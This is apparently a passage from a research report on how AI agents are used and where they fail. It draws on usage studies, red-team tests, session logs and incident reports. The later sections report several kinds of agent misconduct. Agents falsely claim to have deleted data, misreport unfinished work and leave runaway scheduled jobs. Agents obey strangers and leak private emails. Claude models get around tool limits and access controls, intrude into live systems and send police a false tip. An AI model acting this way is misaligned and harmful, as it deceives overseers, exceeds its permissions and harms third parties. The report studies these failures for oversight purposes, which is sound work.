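The most detailed count is in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and at Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay. It analyses a two-week sample of 1.42 million tasks from a platform that runs agents for programming, data analysis, office work and automated operations. People started 64.2% of the tasks, and automatic triggers started the rest.

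A person may have scheduled an automatic start weeks earlier, so such a start doesn't mean that the agent chose the work. The count also doesn't measure how independently an agent works after the start. If someone types a request and the agent then runs alone for an hour, the task still counts as started by a person.

People mostly started tasks during working hours, while automatic tasks ran more evenly through the day. Many automatic tasks were repeated runs of the same job, and 88.3% of these runs came from jobs that typically repeated at least every 30 minutes.

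This doesn't mean that 88.3% of the jobs ran that often. A check that runs every five minutes produces 288 runs a day, and a morning briefing produces one. In an office with one such check and 20 daily briefings, the check would produce 94% of the runs but be only one of 21 jobs. On the platform, the median interval between runs was 30 minutes when each job counted once, and 5.5 minutes when jobs with more runs counted for more.

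The automatic tasks also used a different mix of tools. Commands made up 81.5% of their tool calls, compared with 48.7% in tasks that people started. Searching and reading made up 8.4%, compared with 32.4%. This pattern would fit routine checks that run a ready-made script, although the tool counts alone can't confirm it.

### Why a third of the tasks is not a third of the work

| | Started by a person | Started automatically |
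|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| Median duration | 21.1 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Duration of the longest 1% | At least 24.5 minutes | At least 5.1 minutes |
| Median number of model calls | 2 | 2 |
| Model calls in the busiest 10% | At least 12 | At least 5 |
| Median input per call | 52,000 tokens | 27,400 tokens |

If every task lasted as long as the median for its type, automatic tasks would account for about 17% of the total running time. The true share is probably lower, because the longest tasks that people started ran much longer than the longest automatic ones.

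The researchers don't report what share of model calls came from automatic tasks, but it was less than 39%, because sessions that contained only tasks started by people made 61.0% of all calls. The daily pattern suggests a lower maximum for working hours. Calls on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, so if automatic tasks made as many calls by night as by day, they made at most 17.6% of daytime calls.

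Many automatic tasks may also carry little risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate almost a million tool calls by customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Status checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0 for autonomy, among the highest scores, but only 1.1 for risk.

Ant Group seems to be interested in its figures mainly for technical reasons, since the paper is about running such a platform efficiently. But the researchers keep the platform's total workload confidential, and people may use a company platform for a different mix of tasks than a private OpenClaw installation.

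### What pauses do to the cost of rereading

The median model call in the Ant Group sample had about 70,000 tokens of input and 188 of output. The median cached share of the input was 98.1%, though 6.3% of calls had no cached input. In Alzahrani's 115-day case, about 83% of all tokens were cached. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a few long calls without cached text can considerably lower a share of the total but hardly change a median.

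Providers keep cached text only for a limited time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* covers a coding agent whose cache expired after five minutes. Most pauses in its sessions lasted one to ten minutes, so the cache had often expired by the time people came back. This happened at least once in 59.4% of the sessions, and processing the text again accounted for 31.5% of the estimated cost of all sessions.

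A heartbeat every half hour would always come too late to use the cache under this rule. At the prices the researchers used, reading a 100,000-token history from the cache costs $0.05, while processing and storing it again costs $0.63. The agent's 48 daily heartbeats would therefore cost about $30 instead of $2.40, before it did any work. If each heartbeat started a fresh session with 5,000 tokens, the cost would be about $1.50 a day, even without any cached text.

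### How long do agents run?

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. Among OpenAI employees who used Codex on 11 June 2026, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, up from about 38 in early April. The total can exceed 24 hours because it includes the hours of each agent running at the same time.

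Anthropic's February study timed single turns in Claude Code. A turn ended when the agent finished, the agent asked a question or the user stopped it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell slightly.

The two companies' figures are compatible because OpenAI's are daily totals of agent time and Anthropic's are the lengths of single turns. A person who sends 200 requests that take 45 seconds each has the same daily total, 2.5 hours, as a person who assigns one job that takes 2.5 hours. Their turn lengths would differ, but turn lengths don't show how many turns a person had in a day or how many agents ran at once.

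| Study | What the researchers timed | Median | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | All of an OpenAI employee's agent turns in a day, added together | 2.5 hours | About 71 hours (99th percentile) |
| Anthropic, February | One turn in Claude Code | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes (99.9th percentile) |
| *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* | One task that a person started | 21.1 seconds | 24.5 minutes (99th percentile) |

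How long a session stays open is a poor measure of how much work is done in it. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports that the median coding session was active for only 20% of its lifetime and spent the rest waiting, often for a person to reply or approve something. At that rate, a session open for five hours would contain about one hour of work by the model and its tools.

The Ant Group sample is newer than Anthropic's and has a shorter median, so there is no sign that the typical piece of agent work has become longer. The comparison is loose, however, because the platforms have different users and a task isn't the same as a turn.

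Other recent studies count steps instead of minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports roughly ten actions per prompt in Claude Code, based on about 400,000 sessions. *TraceLab* (2026), which covers Claude Code and Codex, reports an average of 11 tool calls per request. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, covers 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. These sessions included 761 million model calls, or more than 55 per session.

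A few very long sessions raise the average number of requests per session. *TraceLab* reports a mean of more than nine, but the top 1% of sessions had at least 137. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) covers 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools, half of which contained only one message from the user.

All these figures largely exclude scheduled work. Johnston and colleagues left out turns that weren't interactive, such as those started by a batch script, and both Anthropic studies cover only interactive Claude Code sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that the use it excluded is a substantial share of the total. Someone whose agent ran on a schedule every night could therefore be counted as a light user.

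### How unusual are OpenAI's employees?

Johnston and colleagues compared OpenAI's employees with customers in June 2026. The employees have no limit on how much they use the company's models. They also received training sessions from the company, and they share tips and procedures with one another.

| | Customers with personal accounts | Customers in organisations | OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|---|
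| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex within four weeks | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of the text that both products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The researchers warn that the employees aren't representative, but suggest that their use may show how people elsewhere will use agents in the future. OpenAI has an interest in that idea because it sells Codex, and all six authors worked for the company, two of them as paid contractors. Other organisations may never have the same conditions. A hospital or a university usually has to pay for each additional agent, and its confidential files may be off limits to agents.

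Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's monthly output of AI-generated text rose more than 50-fold. Much of the increase may reflect the move from chat to agents, which generate text each time they call a tool or revise a file, so it isn't evidence that researchers achieved 50 times as much.

### Are people too cautious with their agents?

Anthropic found that experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from checking every step in advance to watching for problems.

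That is plausible, but users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it, and those who found it unreliable may have left long before. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users eventually changing that setting.

The study also concludes that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. One argument is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually making better use of abilities the models already had. But the longest turns became shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so the trend depends partly on who is using the product.

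Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that a model may need far less time for the same tasks. The estimate also assumes a success rate of 50%, which would be too low for most unsupervised work. Anthropic sells Claude Code and would benefit if customers delegated more, so this conclusion deserves more scrutiny than the turn lengths.

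### What do people ask agents to do?

Much of the recorded work is programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the tool calls by Anthropic's customers in the February study. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available tools that developers can connect to agents. Tools for software development made up 67% of the collection and 90% of the downloads. Stein works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which, unlike Anthropic, does not sell agents. But a downloaded tool may never be used, and programmers are probably more likely than others to download one.

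Stein also found that agents are gaining power to change things. Tools that act, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The other tools only read or analysed information.

"Programming" covers more than writing code. Anthropic's June study sorted Claude Code sessions by their main purpose:

| Main purpose | Share of sessions |
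|---|---|
| Fixing code | 26% |
| Writing new code | 25% |
| Running and configuring software | 17% |
| Planning a change or exploring existing code | 14% |
| Data analysis, documents and presentations | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%. Codex customers also used their agents mainly to write, understand, test and run software. OpenAI's employees used theirs more for research and business tasks, such as recruiting and sales.

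Repeated work is harder to find in these logs, but the use of skills is some evidence of it, because a skill stores a procedure for later use. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. These figures overstate how many people had written down their own procedures, because they include skills that come with Codex, such as image generation. But Johnston and colleagues report that skills written by users and their organisations were among the main sources of the growth.

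People also gave Codex larger tasks. For a sample of personal accounts, a language model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Part of this increase may come from users sending more requests. If one request in 100 is that large, a user who sends ten requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one large request, and a user who sends 50 has about a 39% chance.

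The type of product also affects how people delegate. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations that produced a blog post or an article. The median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the company's chat and office products, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The comparison doesn't show whether the texts were equally good or how much people rewrote them afterwards.

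### How many researchers use agents?

Product logs rarely show what share of a profession uses agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Although 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used one, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

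Of the researchers who used coding agents, 97% used AI to generate code, mostly to analyse data. Only a third of all AI users in the survey had used it to draft prose.

The regular agent users had posted about 75% more working papers than colleagues in the same field and at the same career stage, but the survey found no evidence that they submitted more papers to journals. They may have been more productive before they started using agents. Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, and the true share of agent users in early 2026 may have been below 20%. A randomised experiment with the same researchers is under way and should give a better estimate of the effect on their output.

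### What AI developers delegate

People who build AI agents for a living are at the other extreme. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team with contact addresses at Fudan University in Shanghai used agents to develop a language model of the same name. The developers analysed 769 task records from 56 participants. Of the 739 tasks with a clear answer about AI use, 713 (96.5%) involved AI. The participants mostly had agents train and test models, repair failed experiments, prepare data and report on progress.

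For 22 of the participants, the developers also measured how many actions the agents took per human prompt. The median rose from 11.0 to 28.5 between 7 August and 4 September 2026. The starting level was close to the Claude Code average of about ten, though the two studies may define an action differently.

The increase could mean that people gave their agents larger tasks, or that agents took 28 steps to do a job that used to take 11. The project may also have reached a stage with more routine experiments. The developers argue that the increase shouldn't count as growing autonomy, because people still made most of the decisions. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and 93.4% of those about goals, although the agents often proposed the method.

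Participants said that a third of the completed tasks would have been impossible without AI. They were judging from memory, and they were building the AI agent that the paper presents to the public under the subtitle "The Dawn of Agentic Superintelligence". The records of difficulties are more informative, since the developers had less reason to exaggerate them.

In 588 tasks, participants described the most serious problem and what resolved it. The agent recovered without help in 23.0% of cases, and a person helped in 76.0%. People usually supplied missing context or clarified the request (35.2%), or they diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They rarely edited part of the work themselves (3.2%) or took it over (0.7%). Later tasks often needed a similar diagnosis. The researchers had learned from the earlier failure, but what the agents had learned stayed in the old session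 or its records.

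## What went wrong in live use, and who noticed?

People can correct an agent only after someone notices a problem, which is fairly easy when a developer is watching the screen and much harder when the agent works overnight or on someone else's website. Alzahrani's count of 889 governance events is unsorted, so it can't be used to tell how often things went wrong. Better evidence comes from a study that tried to make agents fail, logs of ordinary coding sessions, users' Reddit posts and an AI company's report on its own tests.

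### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

For two weeks in early 2026, Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers test six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, Discord access, memory files and a command line. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the testers were trying to cause trouble and Shapira and colleagues chose which cases to describe.

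In one case, a tester emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and asked it to keep the password secret, then to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After asking the tester to confirm, it reset its entire email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the email program by hand. Ash had asked before acting, as the students at Virginia Tech wanted their agent to do, but it got permission from the tester rather than its owner.

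Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox for an invented man whose emails contained a Social Security number and bank details. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the number, but later gave the same stranger whole emails that contained it. Ash made a similar mistake, giving a stranger a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. If Jarvis's owner had been real, he could have lost money.

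The testers also told Ash and a third agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly half as many as one average logged event in Alzahrani's environment. Although this token use was trivial, the agents also started a project nobody had asked for, and Flux created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. In a related test, a tester asked Ash to monitor a file, and it started two scripts that would never stop, then reported that the setup was complete. When the tester asked what ten such requests would do, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources, but it left the scripts running.

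In a fourth case, Ash published a report on its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them objected. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the researcher kept demanding more. Ash eventually deleted all the names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people, until its owner told it to stay. A second researcher noticed that Ash had also said the record was gone, although the names were still in the conversation the model was reading.

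Ash, Flux and Jarvis all ran on Kimi K2.5, so these cases may partly reflect that model's weaknesses. But the two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 also carried out most of the commands strangers gave them.

### When the agents behaved well

The agent Ash refused under pressure to delete its whole memory file, even when another agent argued that it should. In an earlier monitoring test, Ash checked for changed files for about three minutes, found that nothing more was happening and stopped. One agent detected a tester who had taken the owner's display name in a shared channel, although the researchers still list impersonation among the weaknesses they found. Agents also refused to help forge an email and recognised the manipulation in another unsuccessful attack.

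An agent could show both good and bad judgement in the same exchange. An agent called Doug became suspicious of a stranger who wanted to meet its owner. It refused to arrange a meeting but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

The study provides less evidence about unattended work than its set-up suggests. People initiated most of the agents' actions. Scheduled jobs often failed to start, much as timers had stopped unnoticed before Anderson built Hive. Even after an update fixed some of the faults, the agents did not use heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal unless someone explicitly told them to.

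### What goes wrong in ordinary coding sessions?

Developers who use coding agents usually want them to succeed, so their sessions are a better guide to everyday problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second check removed almost half of the candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

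| What the agent did | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% |
| Misread the request | Built infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | Called a feature finished when it still failed | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | Caused tests to fail | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed the cache for an error in one file | 11.6% |
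| Did more than the developer asked | Changed code in response to a question | 10.2% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | Used the wrong path | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories. The most common problem was failure to follow a clear instruction from the developer, not faulty code.

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. At five minutes each, sorting these out would take about 1,200 hours in total, or three and a half minutes per session. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, about one per 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that nobody had saved there. The count is rough because the language model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of the cases the experts checked.

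### Did the agents notice their own mistakes?

In only 1,504 episodes (9.3%), the conversation showed how the problem ended. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained, and in 5.5% the developer took over. The agent corrected itself in the remaining 3.0% (45 episodes).

The study counted only episodes in which a developer objected or made a correction, so the 3% figure doesn't measure how many of their mistakes agents notice overall. The study left out bugs that agents found and fixed before anyone complained, mistakes that developers silently repaired, and mistakes that nobody noticed. Agents did better when the computer gave them an error message, correcting about a fifth of the badly run commands for which the outcome was visible.

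Command-line sessions resemble the work of a persistent agent more than code-editor sessions do. They had fewer problems per user message (0.051 compared with 0.132), perhaps because the agents worked better or because developers watched them less closely. But 39% of the command-line episodes that caused damage affected the wider project or outside systems, compared with 14% in code editors.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. False reports matter particularly because a user who believes a task is finished has little reason to check it. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting because tests can measure working code much more easily, though their data can't confirm this. The developers had chosen to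 make their logs public, so the results may not apply to companies' private projects.

### What do users complain about?

Reddit posts describe a wider range of problems. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI and coding agents. A language model identified 4,367 posts (2.7%) that described a delegation failure, which the researchers define as an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect, excluding cases where the agent wasn't capable of the work. The resulting taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups. It includes agents that exceed their authority, misrepresent their actions, reveal sensitive information or use up time and money without making progress.

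The 2.7% figure isn't a failure rate either. People are more likely to post about an infuriating day than an uneventful one, and many posts in these forums aren't about a particular task. The language model also found only about two thirds of the failures in a test sample. Mittal and colleagues therefore used Reddit to learn what kinds of failure occur, and asked 73 experienced users how common and serious they are.

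One of the most common failures these users had experienced was an agent that kept running without making progress, while leaks of sensitive information were the least common. Users thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to spot than did those who considered it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may make users more alert, but some users who reported no such failure may also have had one without realising.

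Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied only OpenClaw in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They analysed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts and comments written between 31 January and 26 April 2026, almost the same months when Alzahrani was using it. A language model labelled what mattered to each writer, which part of the agent it concerned and whether the agent met the writer's expectations.

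Agents fell short of expectations more often on cost, access and installation than on the model that produced their output. Of the 18 parts of an agent in the analysis, resource accounting did worst, with expectations met in only 35.3% of posts. One instruction can start a series of tasks that spends money before the user sees any result, so an owner may discover the cost only from the bill. An agent with wide access can also read or delete files that its owner never meant to expose.

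Some of the posts are by people who tried and failed to use OpenClaw, whom a study of active users would miss. Even Shapira and colleagues, who are AI researchers, had similar trouble. Their agents often got stuck during set-up, and people had to install missing software for them.

Some of the contrasts in Ma and colleagues' results come partly from how the categories are defined. Expectations were met in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did a task and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk, but people who write about being exposed to a risk are usually complaining. The language model also assigned the initial labels, and the people who checked them could see what it had assigned, which may have made them more likely to agree. Like the other Reddit study, this one can show which complaints are common but not how many OpenClaw owners have them.

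### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports what the company found by searching millions of transcripts. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

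Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through an online form. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the website contained no description of the killer.

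The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, so it wasted none of their time, but they also had no chance to question it. The police said the tip took two months to detect and report, and called the delay "unacceptable".

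Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The term does not refer to memory files or scheduled jobs. It also describes the police tip poorly, since nothing in the instructions prohibited the tip.

In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) points out that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed, so readers can't calculate a rate. The review was also unfinished, and Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in the meantime. Publishing such cases was still useful, because outsiders would otherwise have learned of few of them.

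### How did each problem come to light?

| Problem | Who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ash's claim that it had deleted an email | The owner, who looked in the online mailbox |
| Emails disclosed to a stranger | The tester who received them |
| Six names in a public post | One of the people named |
| Mistakes in coding sessions | The developer, because the study counted only those |
| Timers that stopped before Hive | Anderson, often hours later |
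| False police tip | Anthropic, which then told the police |
| Use of a link-shortening service | The operator of the service, who contacted Anthropic |

Users noticed most of the problems on this list, but mainly where they could check the agent's claims against something they could see. The disclosed emails are more worrying. The researcher who received them in the experiment reported the failure, but a real thief would have kept quiet, and the owner might never have found out.

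Outsiders can also miss these failures. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. According to CyberScoop, two of the three hadn't detected the intrusion before someone contacted them.

People can find such cases long afterwards if they search the right logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an intrusion from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for the testing organisation METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. An individual owner has far fewer logs to search, but usually no one assigned to do it.

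Agents sometimes recognised a problem themselves, but they didn't always act on it. Flux once mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly explained the confusion but did not step in, and Flux resolved it after about six minutes. In the security tests, one Claude model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised that the systems were live but continued the attack.

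People can also see problems that aren't there. Before the nine-day experiment, the agents' owner panicked and shut Flux down, thinking that two of the agents were stuck in an endless exchange. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages.

### Which failures need a persistent agent?

Most of the failures would still have happened if the agent's files, scheduled jobs and access had been deleted at the end of every session. Ash could have reset its email in a single session, and Jarvis could have disclosed the Social Security number in one. The false tip took a single run. A coding agent can ignore an instruction, or claim that broken code works, within minutes of starting.

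The scripts that never stopped, Flux's scheduled job, and the nine-day exchange all depended on an agent environment that kept running. So did the growing files that two agents kept about a stranger who had asked them to remember every conversation. Ash's report on its first week drew on several days of activity, which an agent without memory would have had trouble reconstructing. An outdated rule can cause trouble only if the agent stores it and reads it again.

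Lasting access is a less clear-cut case. An agent can disclose an email after only a few minutes of access to a mailbox, but staying online for months gives strangers more time to ask for one, and the owner may forget how much access the agent still has.

Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a problem, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without problems. The agent's memory isn't always the cause of repeated problems, since difficult projects and demanding developers would produce the same pattern. The tendency to recur was strongest for badly run commands, where the cause may be a fault in the project or the computer that remains until someone fixes it.

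A persistent agent can also repeat a mistake many times. A faulty scheduled job that runs every half hour will repeat its error 3,888 times in 81 days, which is how long it took the police to learn of the false tip. Tang and colleagues warn that developers currently catch many problems because they are following the work, and that they will catch fewer as agents do more in the background. Owners could limit the repetition by giving every script and scheduled job an end date. That would have stopped the ones Ash and Flux left behind even if nobody had noticed them, but it would not have kept the emails private or prevented the false tip.
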